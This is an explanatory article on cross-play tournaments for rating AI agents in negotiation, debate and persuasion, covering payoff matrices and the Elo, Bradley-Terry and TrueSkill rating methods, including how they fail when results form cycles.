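# Cross-play tournaments for rating AI systems in negotiation, debate and persuasion

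## What a cross-play tournament measures

A cross-play tournament compares AI systems by having them play one another. They meet in pairs or small groups for a task such as haggling over a price, debating a motion or persuading someone to believe something, and the organisers turn the results into a numerical rating for each entrant. Chess federations have rated players similarly for decades. Most entrants are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Strictly speaking, a tournament rates agents, and an agent is a model together with its prompt, tools and settings, so the same model with a new prompt is a new entrant. "Cross-play" means play between different agents. Play between two copies of one agent is called mirror-play, or self-play when developers use it for training.

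Most tests of language models have an answer key, so a model's score on a mathematics test, for example, does not depend on which other models took it. Negotiation has no answer key. Suppose a seller will take anything above $400 and a buyer will pay up to $600. Any price in between is a possible deal, and nobody can tell from a price of $550 whether the seller was skilled or the buyer was weak. In *PieArena*, a benchmark that draws on business-school negotiation exercises, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe that the two parties determine the outcome jointly, "precluding a fixed answer key".

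This problem is worse for persuasion, because persuaders are scored on how much they change someone else's mind, and a stubborn target lowers every persuader's score. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) assumes that persuasiveness has no gold standard, so it tests only whether different measures of it agree. A negotiation at least ends in terms that someone can count, but the rules of a debate don't settle who won, so a judge (a person or another model) has to decide.

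*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes evaluating agents on tasks from evaluating them against other agents, where the task is to beat the opponent. In the second setting, a score depends on both the agent and its opponents, so adding a weak opponent raises the agent's average even though the agent has not changed.

Safety evaluators want these ratings so they can track how persuasive, deceptive and good at bargaining models are becoming. The International AI Safety Report lists manipulation among the malicious uses of general-purpose AI, and the European Union's code of practice commits providers of the most capable models to assessing it, as Dementaviciute and colleagues note. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Google DeepMind (2026) calls that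 threshold exploratory and uses it to track models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour.

The worry about bargaining is the more mundane one that people with weaker agents will get worse deals. This happened in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace in December 2025 where Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice that they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Such differences have to be measured because users may not notice them.

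### Four designs

The simplest way to score agents without an answer key is to give them all the same opponent. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this with fifteen models, ranging from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude-Fable-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Whenever a test needed someone to persuade, they used the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1-mini. The opponent can also be a small panel. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), nine language models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families all bargained with the same four counterpart designs. With fixed opponents, a new model can be tested later without changing the other models' scores. Dementaviciute and colleagues left arena-style tournaments out of their comparison because the results there depend on which other models are playing.

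Even when the opponent is fixed, the ratings still depend on which opponent was chosen. When Dementaviciute and colleagues reran two of their tests with a Claude model as the target, the order of the persuaders mostly held, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). A less similar target can change the order more. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a comparison of six persuaders, one of them a "naive" policy with only trivial arguments. The naive policy was tested against two targets run by language models, ranking first against one and second against the other, but it ranked last against a target built on an explicit probability model of beliefs. The paper also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive against that target than against the language models. Perhaps language-model targets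 share weaknesses, so that swapping one for another is a weak test of how much the rankings depend on the target.

In mirror-play, an agent plays against a copy of itself. In one PieArena scenario, for instance, two copies of a model negotiate a job offer with several terms to show how much value they can find together. Mirror-play can't measure competitive strength, because in a contest with one winner and one loser, every agent, regardless of skill, wins exactly half its games against itself once the copies have swapped sides.

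Cross-play pits each agent against the others. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran ten models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, through 22 social games, including bargaining, bluffing and hidden-role games such as Werewolf, where some players win by lying about whose side they are on. Because "a model's score depends on whom it plays", they matched each model with a balanced set of the others, in every role, and excluded mirror-play. Cross-play also gets harder as the entrants get better, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the August 2025 announcement of its Kaggle Game Arena, points out. A fixed opponent from 2023 can no longer separate new models once most of them beat it nearly every time. The drawback of cross-play is that the standard of comparison changes whenever an agent enters or leaves the opponent pool, the set of agents against which an agent earns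 its rating.

Chatbot Arena, probably the best-known ranking of language models, compares models that never interact, so it isn't a cross-play tournament. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it separately, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had gathered about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Chatbot Arena*) used these votes to estimate a "win matrix", the probability that a person prefers one model's answer to another's. The arithmetic is the same as for a tournament, but neither model sees what the other wrote. Neither can exploit, bluff or concede to the other, and the kind of answer a model writes doesn't depend on which model it is paired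 with. A high rank therefore shows that people like a model's answers, but is no evidence of how the model copes with an opponent who pushes back.

Chatbot Arena provides a good argument for comparing models in pairs, because voters' preferences between two answers were more stable than their absolute standards. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because voters were getting harder to please. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

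### An older meaning of "cross-play"

Before anyone ran tournaments of chatbots, researchers on cooperative AI used "cross-play" to test whether agents trained separately can work together. In a simple example, two players choose from ten identical levers, and each scores a point if they pull the same one. Two agents that trained together will have settled on a lever and will score every time, but agents from different training runs will usually pull different levers.

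*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) found this on a large scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and must rely on hints. Agents trained by one standard method scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but agents from separate runs of the same method averaged 2.52 when paired with each other. The agents had invented private codes. One would hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would take it to mean "play your second card".

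*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) still uses the term this way. It arranges scores in a grid, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal and all other pairs off it, and treats a large gap between the two averages as a sign that agents rely too much on arbitrary conventions. Both players share one score in that setting, so a high cross-play score means both did well. In a competitive tournament, one agent's high score may mean a low score for its opponent.

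### Payoff matrices, zero-sum games and roles

That grid is a payoff matrix. Each row is an agent, each column is an opponent, and each cell is the agent's average result against that opponent. In a game that ends in a win or a loss, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability *p*ᵢⱼ that *i* beats *j*. Since *p*ᵢⱼ + *p*ⱼᵢ = 1, the entries above the diagonal determine those below it. The diagonal holds the mirror-play results, and the other cells hold the cross-play results.

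Organisers can only estimate the table's true entries, because they run a finite number of matches. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) call the result an empirical game, meaning a model, built from simulated play, of a contest too complicated to write down. They warn that such a table is noisy and typically covers only some of the strategies the real game allows. A tournament of ten agents, for example, samples only ten of an enormous number of ways to negotiate.

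A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Chess and a debate with a single winner are both zero-sum. Haggling over a price is nearly zero-sum, since each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, but both sides lose if they miss a deal that would have suited both. In a general-sum game, the players' combined payoff can vary. Negotiating a job offer that covers salary, start date and location is general-sum, because a candidate who cares most about location can give way on the start date and leave both sides better off. Each cell then needs two numbers, one per player, instead of a single probability.

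How a tournament scores negotiations can change which negotiator ranks higher. Suppose one negotiator takes 60 points from a deal worth 100, and another takes 90 from a deal worth 200. If the tournament records only who got the larger share of each deal, the first ranks higher because it outscored its counterpart and the second did not. If the tournament records points, the second ranks higher.

Many contests also give the players different roles, such as buyer and seller, first and second speaker, or persuader and target, so a payoff matrix has to record which player had which role. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3) each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. This makes 25 pairings, compared with 10 if roles and self-play are ignored. A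 model can be strong in one role and weaker in another. He et al. found that GPT-5-mini was the best of their ten models on the loyal side of Resistance, a game about hidden saboteurs, but ranked near the middle as a saboteur.

### Three questions for one number

A rating reduces an agent's results against different opponents to a single number. Suppose three agents play a win-or-lose game in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

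| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 30% | – | 45% | 30% |

On average scores the order is A, B, C. Whether that is the right order depends on what someone wants to know.

People use ratings partly to predict who would win a match. The averages predict well for A against B and for B against C, but they pick the wrong favourite for A against C, because C has the lowest average and still beats A, which has the highest, three times in five. No other three numbers would fix this, since A would have to be rated above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Elo and Bradley-Terry, the usual methods for turning results into ratings, have the same limitation because both predict a match from the difference between two such numbers.

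Someone choosing an agent to send into a marketplace needs to know instead which one does best against the population it will meet there. The averages above apply to a population in which each agent meets its two rivals equally often. If 80% of counterparts are copies of A, 10% are B and 10% are C, and a match between two copies of the same agent counts as 50%, then C wins 56% of its matches, A wins 51% and B wins 36%. This change in opponents makes C, which came last before, the best choice, even though every entry in the matrix is the same.

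The remaining question is which agent is hardest to beat. This matters if an adversary can choose which agent to send, because each agent should then be judged by its worst result rather than its average. A is the hardest to beat in this pool, since its worst opponent, C, beats it 60% of the time. B and C each have an opponent that beats them 70% of the time, so they tie on this measure despite the five-point gap between their averages. In game theory, C is called the best response to A within this pool because it does better against A than any other agent does. An agent's exploitability is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beating it. The table gives only a lower limit on exploitability, because stronger opponents may exist outside the pool. For example, a fourth agent built by someone who had studied A's habits might beat A 90% of the time.

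## How Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill turn results into ratings

Bradley-Terry, Elo and TrueSkill all assume that every agent has a hidden strength and that the stronger of two agents is more likely to win. Bradley-Terry estimates these strengths from the whole record of matches at once, whereas Elo and TrueSkill update their estimates after each match.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each agent *i* a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

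πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An agent of strength 3 therefore beats an agent of strength 1 three times in four. Leaderboards usually publish the logarithm of the strength, stretched to the scale that chess players know. With a rating *R* equal to 400 × log₁₀ π, the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of matches, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one. Only the difference between the two ratings matters. This additivity assumption fails when results form cycles. The model also assumes that matches are independent and that strengths stay constant.

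To estimate the strengths, organisers look for the values that make the actual results most probable. If *i* beat *j* wᵢⱼ times, the probability of the whole record (its likelihood) is the product, over all ordered pairs, of πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) raised to the power wᵢⱼ. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives one equation for each agent:

wins of *i* = sum over *j* of nᵢⱼ × πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

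Here nᵢⱼ is the number of matches between *i* and *j*. The left side is the number of matches *i* won, and the right side is the number the model predicts. The two are equal for every agent at the best fit. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) relies on this property to work out how many matches such a fit needs.

In a balanced round robin, where every pair of agents meets equally often, Bradley-Terry always ranks agents in the same order as a count of their wins. If the fit rates A above B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every third agent and wins more than half of the matches between the two. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's. Since the equation makes predicted totals equal actual totals, A must have won more matches. The fit also estimates the spacing between agents, which the order alone doesn't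 show. It is also useful when the schedule is unbalanced, because a plain count of wins would then favour whoever met the weakest opponents.

### Anchors

Multiplying every strength by the same number, or adding the same number of points to every rating, leaves every win probability unchanged. The matches can only determine the differences between ratings, so someone has to choose the scale's zero point.

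One option is to fix the average rating. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so each agent's strength equals its odds of beating an average agent. The drawback is that the average depends on which agents are in the pool. If a weak agent enters, the other agents' ratings go up to keep the average fixed, even if the gaps between them haven't changed.

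The alternative is to fix the rating of one agent, the anchor. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models set programming puzzles for each other. They fixed Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1000 because its name came first alphabetically. GPT-5.4 came out at 1746 and GPT-4o at 135. If they had fixed GPT-4o at 1000, GPT-5.4 would have scored 2611, and the predictions for every match would have been the same. A rating of 1300 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1300 on another unless they share an anchor and the anchor played under the same conditions. The anchor's rating also has no margin of error, because it is chosen rather than estimated.

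### Linking the agents

If an agent has won all its matches, a higher strength always makes its results more probable, so the fit pushes its rating towards infinity. The same happens to a group of agents that never loses to anyone outside it. If two groups have never played each other, any gap between their ratings fits the results equally well.

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that a finite and unique solution exists if and only if, however the agents are split into two groups, each group contains an agent that has beaten someone in the other. Newman found this problem in records of conflicts among 66 wild vervet monkeys, where three monkeys had to be removed before the rest could be rated. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a procedure for analysing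 the results even when some of the estimates don't exist. In AI tournaments, the likely cause of the problem is a new model so much better than the rest that it never loses.

Newman's remedy is to give every agent two imaginary matches against an average opponent, one won and one lost. This keeps every rating finite, but an unbeaten agent's rating then depends heavily on how many matches it has played. An agent that has won ten out of ten against average opponents counts as having won eleven and lost one, which puts it about 417 Elo points above average. After a hundred wins out of a hundred, it would be about 802 points above. Both numbers are rough lower bounds on the agent's strength, given the number of matches, rather than good estimates of it.

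### Ties

The usual way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side, as Henniger and Poesia do. A single tie then links two agents in both directions. The drawback is that ten ties between two agents count the same as five wins each.

A model by Davidson, which Newman describes, predicts ties directly. It adds a third term to the bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(*i* wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

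P(tie) = 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

The extra number ν is the odds of a tie between two equal agents, so at ν = 0.5 they tie a third of the time. Ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows. In a balanced round robin, this model still ranks agents by wins plus half their ties, so it changes the gaps between ratings but not their order. However, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that explicitly modelling ties significantly improved the fit to Chatbot Arena's votes.

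### Fitting the three-agent example

Suppose the three agents introduced earlier play ten matches per pair, with A beating B 70% of the time, B beating C 70% of the time and C beating A 60% of the time. A then has 11 wins, B has 10 and C has 9. Zermelo's method finds their strengths by repetition, because no formula gives them directly. Every agent starts at strength 1. The next estimate for agent *i* is its number of wins divided by the sum, over its opponents, of nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The first pass gives 11/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C. Further passes converge to about 1.143, 1 and 0.875.

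Zermelo's method can take a long time on large tournaments. Newman rearranged the equation and cut the number of passes from about 1,270 to 12 on simulated tournaments with 1,000 players. Han and colleagues show that his version can fail to converge if it updates all the strengths at once instead of one at a time.

On the Elo scale, with the average at 1000, A gets 1023, B gets 1000 and C gets 977.

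| | Actual | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 53% |
| B beats C | 70% | 53% |
| A beats C | 40% | 57% |
| A's average | 55% | 55% |
| B's average | 50% | 50% |
| C's average | 45% | 45% |

The fit gets every average exactly right, but it gets every match wrong by about 17 percentage points and predicts the wrong favourite for A against C. More matches would only make the estimates of the same 23-point gaps more precise. The problem can't be detected from the ratings alone, because three agents whose results did follow the model, with 23 points between neighbours, would get the same three numbers. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to compare the predictions with the payoff matrix.

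### Elo's running update

Arpad Elo developed his system for chess in 1959, and the world chess federation adopted it in 1970, according to Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (2006), in *TrueSkill*. His version drew its probabilities from a bell curve, but most versions in use today have the same formula as Bradley-Terry. Where they differ from Bradley-Terry is in the estimation. After each match, a player's rating changes by

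K × (S − E)

where S is the actual score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and usually ½ for a tie), E is the score that the current ratings predict, and K is a step size that the organisers choose. In chess, K is typically 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

Suppose A has a rating of 1500, B has 1600, and K is 32. The formula gives A an expected score of 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and B loses the same amount, leaving them at roughly 1520 and 1580. If A loses, it drops by only about 12 points, because B had the higher rating. With K at 16, both changes would be half as large.

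The quantity S − E is the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood for that one match. Elo therefore takes one small step towards the Bradley-Terry fit after each match and never revisits earlier matches. This requires little computation, since each update needs only the two current ratings, but it also makes the final ratings depend on the order of the matches.

The order of results can determine which agent Elo rates higher. Suppose agents A and B start with equal ratings and play ten matches with K at 32. A wins the first five and B wins the last five. After five matches A is about 134 points ahead, so B's first four wins count as upsets, and each moves the ratings more than any of A's wins did. B finishes about 50 points ahead, which makes it a 57% favourite even though each agent won five matches. If B had won the first five and A the last five, A would have finished about 50 points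 ahead. A joint fit rates them equal in both cases because its likelihood is a product, so the order of the matches doesn't affect it.

Sensitivity to match order can be an advantage when rating human players, because someone who has won five in a row recently may have improved. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between matches, and their order usually depends only on scheduling. A joint fit can work even for players who do change. Coulom (2008) fitted strengths that vary over time to each player's entire history and reported better predictions than Elo or TrueSkill.

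Chatbot Arena first used Elo. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which processing the same votes in reverse order shifted the models' ratings substantially. Chiang and colleagues moved the site to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, when it had about 130,000 votes, and reported significantly more stable ratings. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) state that if true strengths exist, Bradley-Terry's joint fit approaches them as matches accumulate, but Elo's running update does not. That condition fails in the A-B-C example, where no set of strengths is true.

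People often use the name "Elo" for ratings computed by other methods. Henniger and Poesia, for example, call their ratings Elo ratings but compute them with a joint Bradley-Terry fit. On modern leaderboards, "Elo" often refers only to the 400-point scale.

### *Elo Uncovered*

When language models were still commonly rated with running Elo updates, *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how unreliable those updates could be. It simulated 1,000 matches between two models, shuffled the order up to 10,000 times, and recomputed the ratings each time from a starting value of 1400. If one model won at least 60% of matches, a single order was enough for a reliable ranking. If it won 51%, the ranking from a single order was unstable, and a large K made this worse. Human votes on early open models showed the same pattern. Flan-T5-XXL beat Flan-T5-XL by 64% to 36% and consistently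 ranked above it, while the ranking of two sizes of Dolly-v2, which split 51% to 49%, was much less stable. The paper recommended averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders.

A single joint fit has made that advice largely unnecessary, since it removes the effect of order completely. The results are still subject to chance, however. If the better model has a 51% chance of winning each match, it will still lose a 1,000-match series about one time in four, and any method that fits the results will then rank it second.

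*Elo Uncovered* also warns that Elo may fail to keep rankings transitive, but its simulations don't really show this. In one, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A and C never met. With K at 1, the average over 100 match orders put C at 1361, above B at 1343. This happened because C had started at 1400 and, with such small updates, hadn't yet fallen far enough, not because the results contained a cycle. With K at 16, the ranking was correct, with B at 1341 and C at 1333, about the 7-point gap that a 51% win rate implies. Averaging over match orders therefore removes the dependence on order, but the ratings can still depend on K and on the starting ratings.

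### TrueSkill

Herbrich and colleagues built TrueSkill at Microsoft to match players on Xbox Live. Elo has no built-in measure of how uncertain a rating is, so a newcomer and a veteran with the same rating look alike. TrueSkill stores a mean μ and an uncertainty σ for each player, which describe a bell curve of plausible skills. TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance in each match varies randomly around their skill, with a spread β. The player with the better performance wins, unless the two performances are within a set margin of each other, in which case the match is a draw.

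For a match that A wins against B, leaving out draws, the update goes as follows. The total spread *c* comes from c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B², and *t* = (μ_A − μ_B)/c measures how strongly the means favoured A. Then

- μ_A rises by (σ_A²/c) × v(t)
- μ_B falls by (σ_B²/c) × v(t)
- σ_A² shrinks by the factor 1 − (σ_A²/c²) × w(t), and σ_B² likewise

The function *v* is the height of the standard bell curve at *t* divided by the area under the curve to the left of *t*, and *w*(t) = v(t) × (v(t) + t). *v* is large if A was the underdog and close to zero if A was the clear favourite, in which case the ratings change little.

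On Xbox Live, every player started with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and β was half the starting σ. When two newcomers meet, the winner's μ rises from 25 to 29.2 and the loser's falls to 20.8, while σ falls from 8.3 to 7.2 for both. If a newcomer instead beats an established player whose μ is also 25 but whose σ is only 1, the newcomer gains 5.4 points and the established player loses less than 0.1. Basic Elo would have moved both ratings by the same amount.

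One surprising win can raise a newcomer's mean a long way, so Xbox Live displayed μ − 3σ instead. Players started at zero and reached the top of the list only after their results gave good evidence that they belonged there. Like Newman's imaginary matches, the starting bell curve also fixes the scale and keeps an unbeaten player's rating finite.

TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, and the final placings in a contest with many players as an ordering of performances. If one player finishes first and a team of two ties with a fourth player, TrueSkill uses that result to update all four skill estimates. Calculating the updates exactly would be too complicated, so it approximates each one with the closest bell curve. This could be useful for AI tournaments with more than two agents per game, such as multi-party bargaining or Werewolf, but only if members'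 performances add up. A negotiating team with one careless member who reveals the team's lowest acceptable price probably does worse than the sum suggests.

TrueSkill predicted results better than Elo in most types of match, but not all. On thousands of matches from a test version of Halo 2, it put 32.4% of one-on-one opponents in the wrong order before the match, compared with 33.2% for Elo. It also did slightly better in eight-player free-for-alls and in large teams, but slightly worse in teams of four. The difference was much larger when each system was tested on the matches the other predicted would be closest. In one-on-one play, TrueSkill's error rate on these matches was 30.8%, and Elo's was 40.6%.

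TrueSkill ratings still depend somewhat on match order, because each update is an approximation that becomes the starting point for the next. Order wouldn't matter if skills were fixed and the updates were calculated exactly. The system can also add a little uncertainty between matches to allow for changing skills, which gives recent matches more weight. Like Bradley-Terry, TrueSkill predicts a match from the difference between two skills, so it can't represent the A-B-C cycle either.

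### Are small shifts a good sign?

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, chose TrueSkill over Bradley-Terry for a debate tournament because its scores changed less when a new model joined. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and removed the wrong options. One model defended the official answer. Its opponent was told that this answer was wrong, and proposed and argued for another. The judge model, GPT-4o, wasn't told the official answer. It could declare a winner after any round from the second to the fifth, and if it never did, the defender won. There were eleven models, including DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B. Each pair debated every question twice, switching roles, for a total of 5,500 debates.

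Cao and Zhao found only one marginal violation of transitivity after combining the two roles. DeepSeek V3 won the most debates, 759 out of 1,000, and Mistral 7B won the fewest, 230. Ranking the models by Bradley-Terry score gave the same order as ranking them by wins, as it must in a balanced round robin. Ranking them by TrueSkill score also gave that order.

The twelfth entrant was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that Cao and Zhao had trained on the test questions. Its accuracy on the original exam rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its 100 debates against the original model. That is too close to half to support the paper's suggestion that training made it a worse debater. It is decent evidence that memorising the answers didn't make it a much better one, which is an advantage of the debate format.

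When this model joined, DeepSeek V3's TrueSkill score fell from 492.0 to 489.4, while its Bradley-Terry score rose from 1963 to 1981. The Bradley-Terry rise seems to come mostly from keeping the average score fixed. The scores average 1500 both before and after the change, and the new model scored 1244, so the other scores had to rise on average to compensate. All eleven rose, nine of them by 23 or 24 points. An anchor would remove most of this shift. Cao and Zhao instead conclude that one new model can shift Bradley-Terry scores drastically and make a benchmark unstable.

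The gaps between models are a fairer comparison, because re-centring doesn't affect them.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bradley-Terry | 82 | 77 | −6% |
| The same lead, TrueSkill | 23.9 | 21.2 | −11% |

By this measure, TrueSkill was less stable than Bradley-Terry at the top of the table. Lower down, the original Llama 3.1 8B moved more under Bradley-Terry. It moved about 4.5 points beyond the common shift, on a scale where first and last place are 948 points apart, compared with 0.2 on TrueSkill's 210-point scale. Both changes are tiny, and neither method looks unstable.

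Cao and Zhao also prefer TrueSkill because it works with incomplete schedules. Bradley-Terry does too, as long as the matches connect all the agents, directly or through other agents. An incomplete schedule is therefore a reason to avoid plain win counts, but not a joint Bradley-Terry fit.

Stability is a poor test of a rating method, because ratings that never change are perfectly stable. With K set to 1, Elo ratings move very little after each match, and in the simulation by Boubdir and colleagues this setting left C above B. TrueSkill barely changes an established agent's rating, because the agent's σ is small by then. That is sensible if earlier matches have already settled how strong the agent is, but TrueSkill makes the same small change when a new opponent has just exposed a weakness that none of the old ones could exploit, and then it is a mistake.

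A better test is to set some matches aside, compute ratings from the others, and see which method predicts the missing results more accurately. TrueSkill's steadier scores are justified if they also predict better, but if they predict worse, the system is just slow to adjust. Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo in roughly this way on the Halo 2 matches, by checking the forecasts each system made before every game. Cao and Zhao instead base their case for TrueSkill on the size of the rating shifts. For a fixed set of models with a complete record of matches, a joint Bradley-Terry fit with an anchor is probably the safer default, since it has no step size to choose and doesn't depend on match order.

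## When results form cycles

Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill fail on the A-B-C example because its results form a cycle. A cycle is the most obvious way to violate the additivity assumption, but a tournament without cycles can also violate it, and the ratings can then rank the wrong agent first.

### Transitive but not additive

Results have weak stochastic transitivity if, whenever A wins more than half its matches against B and B wins more than half against C, A also wins more than half against C. This only rules out cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. Additivity is stricter still and requires an exact win rate. The odds of A beating C must equal the odds of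 A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. In this example, that gives 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, which is a win rate of 78%.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a family of weakly transitive examples in which Elo ranks the agents in the wrong order. In these examples, one agent narrowly beats both of the others, and one of those two beats the other by a wide margin. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. A should rank first because it has the edge over both opponents. But B averages 67.5% and A only 55%, so a Bradley-Terry fit to a round robin puts B about 63 points above A and gives B a 59% chance of beating A. With A at 55% against both opponents, the fit ranks B above A whenever B beats C more than 65% of the time. An agent that steers every match towards a close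 finish could have results like A's.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder case. Three agents compete in five sports, and one agent finishes ahead of each rival in most of the sports, but its Elo rating only ties for first place.

Strong transitivity prevents this kind of mistake in a round robin, because the winner of any pair does at least as well as the loser against every third agent and so collects more wins overall. A Bradley-Terry fit can still predict win rates poorly. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The fit ranks the three correctly but predicts 67%, 64% and 78%. Strong transitivity is therefore enough for a ranking, but forecasting matches requires additivity or something close to it.

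### How separate skills can produce a cycle

For results to form a cycle, the skill that decides the match has to change with the opponent. Having several skills isn't enough. Suppose a debater's strength is a weighted sum of its scores for evidence, rebuttal and style, with the same weights in every debate. The sum is a single number, so the results still fit Elo, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out.

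Imagine a debate over three issues, where the judge gives the win to whoever argues more of them better.

| | Cost | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on cost and fairness, B beats C on cost and safety, and C beats A on safety and fairness. All three agents have the same total, so a judge who added up the scores would call every debate a tie. The cycle comes from the judge's rule, which counts the issues won and ignores the margins. (Judges can create cycles in other ways too.)

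*Intransitive Machines* (2018) describes a cycle that involves no judge and no chance. Each of three shafts carries a large gear, a small gear and an empty stretch, in a different order. When two shafts stand side by side, their gears meet at only one position, and the shaft with the smaller gear there turns faster. In these pairings, the first shaft turns faster than the second, the second faster than the third, and the third faster than the first.

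Bluffing games can work the same way. An agent that bluffs constantly beats a cautious one that folds too easily. The cautious agent bets only on strong hands, so it beats one that calls every bet. The agent that calls every bet beats the constant bluffer. Each agent has a different weakness that one of the others exploits, so none of the three is the best player.

### Splitting the payoff matrix in two

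Balduzzi and colleagues measure how much of a payoff matrix a single rating can capture. Their method requires an antisymmetric matrix, where the entry for A against B is the negative of the entry for B against A. Subtracting one half from every win rate produces one. In the A-B-C example, A then scores 0.2 against B, B scores 0.2 against C, and C scores 0.1 against A.

Each agent's rating is the average of its row, including the zero for the agent against itself. The ratings are (0 + 0.2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.033 for A, 0 for B and −0.033 for C. The difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive part of their result, and the rest is the cyclic part.

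| | Win rate minus one half | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| B against C | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| C against A | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0.167 |

The transitive part is 0.033 between neighbours and 0.067 between A and C. The cyclic part is 0.167 in every pair, always in the direction of the cycle. Each agent's cyclic part adds up to zero, since A gains as much against B as it loses against C, so it doesn't show up in averages. Mathematicians call this split a Hodge decomposition. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole matrix. In this example, the cyclic part makes up 93% of that total.

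The same split also works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning. Elo ratings can reproduce every win rate if and only if the odds around every triangle of agents multiply to 1. For A, B and C, the product is 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/2, or about 8.2.

The cyclic part measures any departure from additivity on the chosen scale, so its presence doesn't prove that there is a cycle. In the example where A beats both opponents 55% of the time, the cyclic part is 0.133 in every pair, although there is no cycle. Even results that follow Elo perfectly have a small cyclic part if the split uses win rates instead of log-odds. For example, win rates of 75%, 75% and 90% are exactly additive in log-odds, but splitting the win rates themselves gives a cyclic part of 0.033.

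Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, combine the two parts into one measure:

(1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the transitive part)

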